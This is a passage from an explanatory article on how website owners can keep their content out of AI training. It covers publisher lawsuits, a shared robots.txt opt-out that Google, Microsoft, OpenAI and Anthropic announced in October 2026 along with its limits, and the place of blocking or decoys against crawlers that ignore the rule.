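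Lawsuits are the only defence that can force a company to pay or to change what it does. The New York Times has sued Microsoft, and Reddit has sued Anthropic. Few bloggers could afford to sue, but small sites may still benefit from a large publisher's lawsuit because a ruling can set a rule for the whole industry.

The newest alternative is a shared opt-out from AI training, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on October 30, 2026. Until now, site owners have had to list each company's crawler separately in robots.txt. The new entry specifies AI training instead of a particular crawler, so it applies to every participating company. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that owners can apply it to all or part of a site, and that it won't affect rankings in Google or Bing.

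None of the four companies had begun to honour the opt-out when they announced it. Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027, and Google plans to follow early that year. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises to honour it "in the coming months" and calls it a "voluntary effort". Anthropic, whose engineer Kevin Kelley wrote the proposal, has started building support for it but hasn't given a date.

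The opt-out also covers less than many owners want. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that it is not an official internet standard and doesn't let owners state a separate preference about search. It deals with training, but the industry's attention has moved to how models use pages to answer questions. Google's version is a partial exception because it also keeps a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages.

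Companies may still have reasons to comply. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European AI developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow preferences that website owners state in machine-readable form. If the four companies keep their promise, an owner can stay out of their future training data by adding a few lines of text, and will have little reason to plant nonsense for their crawlers.

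The opt-out won't stop companies that haven't joined or crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers, so site owners will still need blocking or decoys against them. A clear, shared rule would at least make it easier to aim a trap only at crawlers that break it.
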